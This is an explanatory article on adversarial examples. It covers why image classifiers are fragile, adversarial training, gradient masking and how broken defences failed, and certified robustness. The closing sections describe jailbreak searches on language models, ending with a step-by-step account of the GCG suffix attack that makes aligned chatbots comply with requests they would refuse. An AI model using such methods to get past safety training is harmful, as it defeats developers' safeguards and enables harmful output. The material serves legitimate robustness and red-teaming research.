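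A random direction has a component of only about 1/√n along the perpendicular to the boundary. Half of all random directions lead away from the boundary and never reach it. Along the others, a search has to travel about √n units, which is 388 here, to get 1 unit closer. An all-black image is also 388 units from an all-white one, so the search would normally leave the space of valid images first. The chance that a random direction reaches the boundary within 10 units is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap between random and worst-case directions in weight space.

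There are usually adversarial examples nearby in more than one direction. In the same interview, Carlini described an experiment in which researchers found the best direction for attacking an image, then the best direction perpendicular to that, and so on. Dozens of perpendicular directions worked, though later ones were a little less effective. But a random direction would have only about 0.03% of its squared length along even 50 such directions combined, so a random search would still miss them.

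This explains how a search can miss a nearby boundary, but not why the boundary is nearby in the first place.

### Small changes that add up

The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Take a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the image's n numbers by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker may change each number by at most ε. If the attacker raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, every change pushes the score the same way, and the score rises by

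ε × average size of a weight × n

If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by an amount proportional to √n instead.

Suppose every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and the image has 150,528 numbers. If these numbers varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the score would vary by about 1 from one image to the next. Changing each number by 0.005 in the best direction moves the score by 7.5, which is larger than nearly any image's original score. Random changes of the same size move the score by about 0.02.

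Even a simple linear model can be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read digits altered by that much.

A neural network has no single list of weights for its input, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the image plays the same role. This gives an attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

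new image = image + ε × sign of the gradient

If the loss were exactly linear, this would be the best possible attack, because it moves every number as far as the limit allows in the direction that increases the loss. It needs only one gradient. With the same limit as before, it made one neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps. After each step, it moves any input value that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. Because it recomputes the gradient each time, it can follow a curved loss surface. Carlini says ten steps can be enough for an undefended model, but he would use 1,000 to be careful, which takes a minute or two. An earlier attack of his ran for 10,000 steps and used a further search to tune its settings. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) calls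 that attack too complicated because plain gradient descent works nearly as well.

### Are networks linear enough?

The success of a single step suggests that the loss is close to linear around most images. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the paper found that the line from an image to its FGSM example crosses many of them, more than a line in a random direction does. It concludes that these crossings falsify the linear explanation.

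That conclusion seems too strong. A function can have thousands of linear pieces and still be nearly straight if the slope changes only slightly from one piece to the next. The linear argument needs the gradient to stay roughly the same over the length of the attack, which the number of pieces doesn't measure.

Three papers prove that following the gradient for a short distance changes the answer of most networks with random weights. Two of them do so by showing that the gradient stays roughly the same over that distance, which makes the network nearly linear there. For a linear function, the distance to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the length of the gradient. In a ReLU network without bias terms, the score equals the length of the image times the length of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them, so the distance is the length of the image times that cosine.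 With random weights, the gradient points in a nearly random direction, so the cosine is about 1/√n, where n is the number of values in the image. For an image with 150,528 values, the boundary is therefore about 0.26% of the image's length away.

The proofs make different assumptions about the network's shape:

- Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, assume that each layer is much narrower than the one before. They prove that the gradient can't become very small near a typical input, but not that it keeps its direction. Gradient descent with small steps therefore changes the sign of the output for most inputs, after moving a distance of about 1/√n of the input's length (ignoring logarithmic factors).
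- Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, allow a hidden layer wider than the input, as long as its width isn't exponential in the input's dimension. One step is enough. For smooth activations, the sharpness of the output as a function of the input is only about 1/√n, so a step of length 1 hardly changes the gradient.
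- Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is too narrow compared with the widest. They also prove that it fails for extremely deep random networks, which compute a nearly constant function and so have no boundary nearby.

These results hold for practically any fixed input, whatever the data look like, but they require the weights to be random. The last proof also assumes that every layer is at least as wide as a multiple of the logarithm of the largest width, with that logarithm raised to the power of 240 or more. No real network comes close to this, so experiments are better evidence for networks of practical size.

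### When any mistake is close to everything

Other theorems start from the data instead of the network. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and a classifier gets 1% of them wrong. Typical inputs are farthest from the errors when all the errors lie in one round cap, like a polar ice cap. But in high dimensions, nearly all the surface lies close to the equator. The height of a random point above the equator has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, so a cap with 1% of the surface begins at a height of about 2.33/√n. In 500 dimensions, a typical input is therefore only about 0.1 from an error.

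Better accuracy helps little. If the classifier gets only one input in a million wrong, the cap begins at 4.75/√n, about twice as far away.

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues studied such a case with two spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network to tell which sphere a point was on, and it made no mistakes on 10 million random points. But its boundary was in the wrong place along most axes, so misclassified points still existed. According to Daniely and Schacham, Shafahi and colleagues extended such results to data from certain generative models the same year.

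These theorems apply to every imperfect classifier, whatever its architecture or training, but only if the data are spread out in the way the theorems assume.

### Real features that are easy to change

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues argued instead that adversarial examples exploit patterns that do help to predict the label, but that a small change can reverse. Carlini's example is a classifier that tells dogs from cats by the fine texture of their fur. If the texture predicts the label perfectly in the training data, training doesn't favor the shape of the ears over texture. An attacker can then fool the classifier by changing the texture, which people barely notice, and leaving the ears alone.

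Fragile features can help a classifier and also make it easy to attack. Suppose an input has 10,000 numbers, and each is +0.03 for dogs or −0.03 for cats, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any one of them predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. Their sum averages +300 or −300 with a standard deviation of 100, so it's right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts each number by 0.06 towards the other class, which is far less than the noise, the sum is wrong 99.9% of the time, even though the classifier relied on real evidence that the attacker then changed.

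To test their explanation, Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a classifier gave them a particular wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. A person looking at this training set might see dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new network learned to label ordinary images correctly. It could only have learned what cats look like from the small alterations, so those must carry information about cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this result among the facts any explanation has to account for.

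The fragile-features account is compatible with the linear argument, which explains how thousands of tiny changes add up. It explains why training gives weight to patterns that tiny changes can reverse. It also explains why an attack on one model often works on another, since models trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so they interfere. If the directions have length 1, the layer's reading for feature j is

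strength of j + sum over other features i of (strength of i × cosine between i and j)

On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, so the total interference stays small. But an attacker can slightly activate many interfering features, choosing the signs so that their effects add up.

Gorton and Lewis studied small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them (greater superposition) and generally became easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when features paired up in opposite directions. Training the networks on attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, an image classifier, versions trained to resist attacks had activations that were easier to break down into separate features, which suggests less superposition. However, Gorton and Lewis couldn't change superposition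 directly in ResNet18, so they couldn't test whether reducing it makes a real classifier more robust.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this more precisely by predicting the attacks themselves. They trained linear networks with a third as many internal dimensions as classes to identify the class with the most evidence. The attacks PGD found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with the directions they had calculated from the interference between features. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts found no adversarial example. Those networks were linear too, so linearity alone isn't enough for an attack to exist. The network also has to respond to something that shouldn't affect the answer.

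The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues compared an attack's effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect interference would predict. For ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the image was represented in two dimensions just before the output, but only 0.16 when it was represented in ten. Part of the high figure is probably unavoidable, because an attack has few ways to move a point in two dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also cautions that the formula for the attack doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability.

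In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect superposition with fragile features. Training a small network on attacks made it drop exactly the 70 weak features and keep the 30 strong ones, so it had fewer features to pack in. But the set-up made this result likely. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attacks were scaled to the whole input, so a typical attack was at least roughly five times as large as an entire weak feature. Features in real images may not divide so clearly into strong and weak.

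### Is it inevitable?

These results don't prove that every good classifier must have adversarial examples. The theorems about random weights may not apply after training, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham ran a small test on trained networks with two to eight layers that told even handwritten digits from odd ones. They rescaled each image to a length of 28, for which their theory predicts an adversarial example at a distance of around 1. Gradient descent found one within a few units for most of 1,000 images, so the theory gave roughly the right scale for these small networks.

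The sphere results have a different weakness, because natural images aren't spread evenly over a sphere. Neighbouring pixels in a natural image usually have similar colours, whereas almost every point in the space of images looks like static. If images of cats and dogs formed two compact, widely separated clusters, a boundary midway between them could be far from both.

Human vision is also a partial counterexample. If the sphere argument applied to photographs, it would apply to any imperfect classifier, including people. People can be fooled to some extent. In an experiment Carlini recounts, people saw images for a tenth of a second, and alterations designed to fool neural networks caused more mistakes than random noise of the same size. But he says an attacker can fool a network after trying about 1,000 images on it, and he doubts that the same number would fool him. The comparison isn't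 entirely fair, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's brain, and a person has time to think and can use context.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough deep network, unlike a linear model, can keep its output constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. So some setting of the weights may well make the network robust, but ordinary training doesn't optimize for robustness.

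### Training against the attack

Adversarial training gives it a reason. At each step, the developer attacks the current model, then trains it to give the correct labels for the altered images. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Madry and colleagues expressed this as a problem with two nested searches:

choose weights to minimise the average, over training images, of the highest loss within ε of each image

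The inner search is an attack on the input, and the outer search is ordinary training. Training with ten PGD steps per weight update takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a version that takes less computation, mixing ordinary images with FGSM examples. It cut their network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 90%, because random changes mostly cancel and seldom produce a difficult image. Bubeck and colleagues recount that Madry and colleagues found that models trained on one-step attacks such as FGSM still failed against attacks with several steps, and that training on those stronger attacks worked better.

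*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each model with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives averages, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column compares each model's accuracy on unaltered images with that of the same or a similar architecture after ordinary training.

| Image set | Largest change allowed | Models | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on unaltered images |
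|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per number | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per number | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per number | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison, which covers models published up to 2024, scored 75.28% under attacks that changed the image by up to 8/255. ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, is harder, but results there have improved too. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported 38.61% as the best result at the time, which is below the average in the table.

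The best robust CIFAR-10 model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model, so it makes almost 13 times as many mistakes on them. The fragile-features account predicts this kind of drop in accuracy. In the example with 10,000 numbers, a classifier that has to withstand shifts of 0.06 must ignore all 10,000, even though together they classify normal inputs almost perfectly.

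### What 70% means to an attacker

Researchers see 70% accuracy under attack as a great improvement on the nearly 0% of an undefended model, but Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that an attacker can "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 76% after four attempts and 97% after ten. Carlini would want 99.999% reliability from a security system, and at that level an attacker would need about 69,000 attempts for a 50% chance of success.

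This calculation assumes that the attacker can switch to a different image between attempts. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after the attack, so repeating the attack on an image where it has already failed may achieve nothing. An attacker who must disguise one particular photograph could therefore fail, while one who needs to get only one of many images past a filter can keep trying different images until one gets through.

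The accuracy figures also apply only to the changes that the test allows. Carlini explains that researchers study small changes because they make the attacker's task harder, but that a real attacker can often make large changes or create an entirely new input. A model that resists every change of up to 8/255 could still misread a stop sign with a sticker on it, because the sticker changes some pixel values by far more.

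## When a gradient attack fails, is the model robust?

When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the attacker's limit, or there may be many that the search didn't find. The measured accuracy under attack is the same in both cases. A defence can therefore score well through gradient masking, which makes the gradient useless to an attacker but leaves the model's errors in place.

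### Defensive distillation

The first well-known case is a defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all classes j)

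The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. In defensive distillation, the developer trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100. The developer then uses its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. Finally, the developer uses the second network at temperature 1.

Distillation cut the success rate of an attack that changed a limited number of pixels from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Papernot and colleagues argued that a high temperature makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input, and that the weights retain this smoothness when the temperature drops to 1. As evidence, they reported that the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images, compared with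 8 images for an ordinary network.

Another cause of those tiny gradients was training at T = 100, which divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to compensate by making them about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016) found in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the total size of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

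Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one's logit is higher by 5 in an ordinary network and by 500 in a distilled one. The gradient of the loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, which is about 0.007 in the ordinary network and 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸ in the distilled one. The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the distilled network's gradient rounds to zero and the attack leaves the input unchanged.

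An attacker can fix this by dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax. That doesn't change which class has the highest logit, so any adversarial example for the rescaled network also fools the original. With this and two smaller changes, Carlini and Wagner made the distilled network give a chosen wrong answer for 96.4% of digit images. Carlini said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that computing the gradients with 64-bit numbers, which can represent values as small as about 10⁻³²⁴, would also have worked.

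In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner attacked distilled networks with 100% success on both digits and CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation added almost no protection, although the attack needed larger changes to the image. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.60 with distillation and 0.33 without it.

Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) that distillation also stopped FGSM, the one-step attack. Carlini and Wagner found that FGSM failed even after they rescaled the logits, and they couldn't explain why. But other attacks succeeded every time, so FGSM's failure is weak evidence that the network is robust. The defence's inventors later accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade it.

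### Recovering a direction

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) sorts the ways a defence can make the gradient unreliable into three groups.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, often because the defence rounds something. For example, a function that rounds brightness to the nearest tenth has a staircase-shaped graph, with a slope of zero on every stair. The staircase as a whole follows a straight line, so the attacker replaces the rounding function with that line when computing the gradient, but still runs the real model to compute the loss. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step of the attack but good enough over many steps. Using the line to compute the loss as well worked much worse or not at all, presumably because the attack was then aimed at a different model.

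Rounding also masks gradients in models compressed to run on small devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that an attacker can avoid this problem by developing the attack on the uncompressed version and then using it on the compressed one.

**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that use randomness, for example by resizing and padding each image at random. Each gradient has a part that all random choices share, which gives the useful direction, and a part specific to one choice. If the specific part is three times as long as the shared part, a single gradient has a cosine of 0.32 with the useful direction. Averaging 100 gradients shrinks the specific part tenfold and raises the cosine to 0.96. The paper that introduced the resizing defence dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible", but averaging gradients defeated the defence.

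**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each step multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁷. One such defence, PixelDefend, uses a generative model to clean the image before classifying it. Since the cleaned image looks much like the original, the attacker can compute the gradient as if cleaning left the image unchanged. Alternatively, the attacker can search only among images that cleaning does leave unchanged.

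A landscape can also be so jagged that its gradient is correct but useless. Take the function x + 0.01 × sin(1000x), which is a steady slope of 1 with tiny ripples. Its exact slope swings between −9 and 11. Averaging the slope over random points with a standard deviation of 0.01 shrinks the ripples' contribution by a factor of e⁵⁰ and leaves the slope of 1. (On a staircase, averaging slopes of zero gives zero, so the attacker has to compare heights instead.)

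*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of averaging against k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change to the input can abruptly change which outputs are kept, and the defence's designers intended these jumps to make the gradient useless to an attacker. Ordinary PGD, which takes many small steps, seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Averaging over 20,000 random perturbations at each step gave a direction that led to adversarial examples.

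| Defence | What spoils the gradient | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns brightness into ones and zeros) | Rounding | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | A long chain of computations | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | Jumps | 50.0% | 0.16% |

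Masking can make adversarial training less effective. An adversarially trained model with thermometer encoding seemed to reach 80% accuracy under attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. Masking had weakened the attack used in training, so the model hadn't learned to resist a stronger one.

### How often defences failed

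Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been reported to resist an attacker who knows the whole model, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two defences, which held up, both used adversarial training.

By 2020 most designers were testing their defences against attacks made specifically for them, but a defence could pass these tests and still be broken. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had passed such tests, and broke every one using only known techniques. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen.

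An attack can also fail without gradient masking if it optimises the wrong objective. One defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each image and measuring how much the logits changed. PGD keeps pushing up the score of the wrong class, so it produces unusually confident mistakes, which the detector catches. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The designers had reported catching 71.4% of attacks, but the detector caught none once Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise. A better gradient for the old objective wouldn't have helped, because that objective favoured the confident mistakes that the detector caught.

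### Warning signs

Some results can't occur if an attack is working properly, so they suggest that the optimiser is failing. Athalye and colleagues list several:

- A one-step attack beats an iterated one. The iterated attack can take more steps in a better-informed direction, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Since random directions so rarely reach a nearby boundary, a useful gradient should win easily. In one of Tramèr and colleagues' cases, a few thousand random attempts per image cut accuracy below 50% after stronger gradient attacks had failed. The classifier was itself random, and sometimes mislabelled even an unaltered image.
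- Success stays below 100% however large the permitted change. An attacker who can change every brightness value by half its range can turn any picture into the same flat grey, which leaves the classifier nothing to go on. This test would have exposed defensive distillation, because an attack with a gradient of zero goes nowhere whatever the limit. For the same reason, success should rise as the limit rises.
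- Attacks transferred from another model beat direct ones. An attacker who has the weights can use the transferred attack too, and has the gradient as well. Thermometer encoding showed this sign, with 67% accuracy under transferred attacks and 80% under direct ones.

A model without these signs isn't necessarily robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it misses some cases of masking, particularly in defences that add random noise.

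*Fluently Lying* (2026) uses the list more cautiously for an object detector. Direct attacks had a large effect and transferred attacks had none, the reverse of the usual sign of masking. But the paper leaves query-only attacks and a full run of AutoAttack to later work. Masking also keeps appearing in new forms. *Auto-ART* reports that the standard evaluation computed incorrect gradients for defences that clean images with a diffusion model, and it finds no single procedure that works for all kinds of system.

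### Diffusion language models

One recent claim is that diffusion language models resist gradient attacks. Instead of writing from left to right, these models start with an answer in which every token is masked and fill it in over many steps. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) compared two of them with two ordinary language models of similar size. Each attack used gradients over 50 steps to search for a suffix of four or eight tokens that, when added to a trivia question, would make the model less likely to answer correctly.

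| Model | Type | Largest drop in accuracy (scale of 0 to 1) | Average gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | −0.02 (a slight gain) | 2,100 |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 0.05 | 1,472 |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 0.44 | 427 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 0.25 | 1,627 |

The gradients hadn't vanished. During the search, the loss rose steadily on the ordinary models, as the attacker wanted, but oscillated on the diffusion models. Yadav and colleagues conclude that the diffusion models' loss surface is too jagged for the search. They limit their claim to short gradient-based suffix attacks, although in their conclusion they write more broadly of natural resistance to gradient-based attacks.

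The oscillation may come from the measurement rather than the landscape. A diffusion model's loss is an average over all the ways of masking the answer, but to save memory, the search estimated each gradient from a single random mask. Suppose the answer has four tokens, and each adds 2 to the loss when masked. Because the search also draws the masking rate at random, it is equally likely to mask any number of tokens from zero to four. The estimated loss would then jump between 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 even if the suffix never changed, and one gradient in five would be exactly zero.

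The warning signs don't settle whether the diffusion models are robust. The reported comparison stops at eight tokens, so it doesn't show whether success would approach 100% with longer suffixes. Random typing errors and word changes lowered the diffusion models' accuracy, with LLaDA's falling from 18.5% to 12.8% on trivia questions. That resembles random search beating gradients, but the comparison isn't fair because the errors affected the whole prompt. Suffixes optimised on the diffusion models lowered the ordinary models' accuracy by 0.12 to 0.15, more than they lowered the diffusion models' own, but this could simply mean that ordinary models are more fragile.

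Another, simpler problem is that Yadav and colleagues counted an attack as effective only if accuracy fell by at least 20%. If that means 20 percentage points, as the figures in the table suggest, an attack on LLaDA could hardly have met the threshold, because the model answered only 18.5% of trivia questions correctly to begin with.

Other groups have had similar trouble with the standard search. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (2026) used it to look for text that would make a newer LLaDA model comply with harmful requests. The search succeeded 16% of the time, compared with about 50% in earlier work on Llama-3-8B. *Where to Start Alignment?* (2025) found the search so inefficient on diffusion models that it changed the objective and the order in which the search tries tokens. Yadav and colleagues cite an attack designed for diffusion models that produced harmful answers nearly every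 time. So some inputs do make these models misbehave, though that attack had a different aim and didn't use short suffixes.

To settle this, someone could average the gradient over enough masks that two independent averages point in nearly the same direction, and use a test where the model has more accuracy to lose, such as a set of science questions on which LLaDA scores 86%. If the loss then rose steadily and accuracy fell, masking would explain the earlier result. If the search still failed with longer suffixes and many more steps, the next things to try would be a search without gradients and suffixes transferred from other models. *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM* (2026) already started some searches from suffixes generated with an ordinary model. If all of these attacks failed, the model would probably be robust.

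### What a failed attack is worth

Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the altered input. A failed attack shows only that one optimiser, with one objective and a limited number of steps, found no input that fools the model. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because an attacker needs only one that does.

Failed attacks are some evidence of robustness when the attempts are varied and skilled. Carlini told the Cognitive Revolution podcast that one of his first two ideas usually breaks an image defence, and that if his best five or ten fail, he probably won't find an attack. But he picks defences that look suspicious to him and mostly skips variations on adversarial training, which he expects to work roughly as reported. His success rate therefore overstates how often defences in general are broken.

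Whether an attack fails also depends on its design. In his retrospective, Carlini recalls that many early attacks used complicated rules to choose which pixels to change. These attacks could fool an undefended network but were very hard to adapt to a defended one.

### Guarantees that don't depend on an attack

Certified defences avoid the problem by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches.

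One way to prove that a model is robust is to check the finished network exhaustively. For ordinary ReLU networks this is NP-complete, so the computation can become infeasible as the network grows. Faster checkers use approximations, and their results are sometimes inconclusive.

Randomised smoothing adds noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions. With Gaussian noise, the winning prediction is guaranteed not to change within a distance equal to the noise's standard deviation times a factor that grows with the winner's share of the vote. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the winner has 99% of the vote, that distance is about 0.58. Attackers also average over noise, but here it helps the defender, because the average can't change abruptly as the input changes. However, each prediction requires running the model many times, and the guarantee holds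 only with high probability because the vote is a sample.

The third approach limits how fast the model's scores can change. If moving the input a distance d never moves the vector of scores by more than L × d, then no change smaller than

(top score − second score) / (√2 × L)

can alter the answer. The √2 is there because one score can fall while the other rises. With L = 1 and scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the guaranteed distance is about 0.5. Computing it takes a single run of the model and no search, so there is no gradient to mask.

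Keeping L small is difficult. A simple upper bound on L is the product of the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch distances. If each of 20 layers could double a distance, the bound would be about a million, and the guarantee would be worthless. Designers therefore use layers that can't stretch distances, which makes the networks harder to train and less accurate.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that most earlier systems of this type had at most 32 million weights and did poorly on ImageNet. They trained networks with one to two billion weights, which raised certified accuracy by up to 8% at a distance of 1. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly with a guarantee that no change within that distance alters the label. A change of that size is still invisible if spread over a whole photograph.

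Smoothing has also improved. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures a change to an image by summing the sizes of the changes to its brightness values. On CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracy of 84.3% for a total change of 0.5 and 76.1% for a total of 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison. The new method is faster because it approximates the model as linear near each image, so its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that approximation unless the error is also bounded. The certified changes are also small compared with those in the usual CIFAR-10 test for adversarial training, which allows each of 3,072 values to change by up to 8/255, for a total of about 96.

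A certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, so a model can have a certificate for a confidently wrong answer. Like accuracy under attack, a certificate covers only changes up to a set size. The third approach doesn't yet extend easily to most language models because they rely on attention layers, which have no simple limit on how fast their output can change. Hu and colleagues had to design their network without attention.

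## Why are attacks on text harder to search for?

An attacker who alters a photograph can change every brightness value a little and follow the gradient. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because the attacker has to either replace a whole token or leave it alone. Gradients still exist for text, but they are much less reliable for guiding the search, and the best search methods available in 2023 missed attacks that researchers knew existed.

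### No small steps

A language model converts each token to an embedding, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, and computes everything else from those vectors. The loss is a smooth function of the embeddings, so it has a gradient. But Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so at each position only 32,000 points in the embedding space correspond to text. If embeddings pointed in random directions, they would be nearly perpendicular, and the distance between any two would be about 1.4 times their length. Related tokens are closer together, but replacing one with another still moves the embedding a long way.

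To predict what a swap will do, an attacker can treat the loss as a straight slope:

estimated change in loss = gradient · (new embedding − old embedding)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. One gradient computation gives this estimate for every possible token at every position. The estimate ignores curvature, which matters more the longer the jump. Suppose the loss has a slope of −1 towards some new token and a curvature of 4. Moving 0.01 of a unit that way changes the loss by −0.01 + 0.0002, so the slope is an excellent guide. If the token is a full unit away, the swap changes the loss by −1 + 2, and the loss rises. An image attacker in this position would take a shorter step, but a text attacker can't.

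An attacker also has fewer inputs to choose from with text. Llama-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ sequences of 20 tokens. If an attacker may change each of a photograph's 150,528 numbers by up to 8/255, each number has up to 17 possible values, which gives about 10^185,000 altered images. However, someone attacking a chatbot can usually write anything, whereas an altered photograph has to stay close to the original.

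Searching for an attack on text also takes longer. Even a careful image attack takes only a minute or two, but Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that the standard gradient attack on text takes one or two hours.

### A test with known answers

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tried two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, on Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned to avoid harmful output. Each attack searched for 30 tokens that would make the model produce a toxic phrase. Even in the easier of two set-ups, ARCA succeeded 8% of the time and GBDA 1%. These low rates could mean either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak.

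To find out which, they built puzzles with known solutions. They put up to a million different token sequences in front of each of several pieces of Wikipedia text and recorded which token GPT-2 predicted next. After "Barack", for example, GPT-2 nearly always predicts "Obama", but an unusual context can make it predict a closing bracket instead. The attack had to find a context that produced the rare token, whose probability they had fixed at one in a million. Brute force had already found such a context, so an attack that failed had missed a solution that existed.

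ARCA solved 11.1% of the puzzles and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. The failures on Vicuna were therefore almost no evidence that it was robust, although the puzzles didn't show that successful attacks on Vicuna existed either.

Carlini and colleagues also attacked models that accept images. These models turn an image into vectors and pass them to a language model, in some cases Vicuna itself. Gradient descent on the image made every model they tested produce the chosen toxic text in 100% of cases, within 500 steps. Inputs that make the language models produce toxic text therefore exist, and a search that could change the input continuously found them easily. It was still unknown whether ordinary tokens could have the same effect, but Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search might show that they could.

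### Propose with the gradient, check with the model

Within weeks, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the conjecture. The paper's method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds a 20-token suffix to a request that the model would normally refuse. The objective is to make the model start its reply by agreeing. The attacker doesn't need to know the full answer, because a model that has started to comply usually continues.

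Each step of the search works as follows:

1. Use the linear estimate to list the 256 most promising replacements at each of the 20 positions, which gives 5,120 possible swaps.
2. Choose 512 of these swaps at random.
3. Run the model on each of the 512 resulting suffixes and measure the actual loss.
4. Keep the suffix with the lowest loss and start again.

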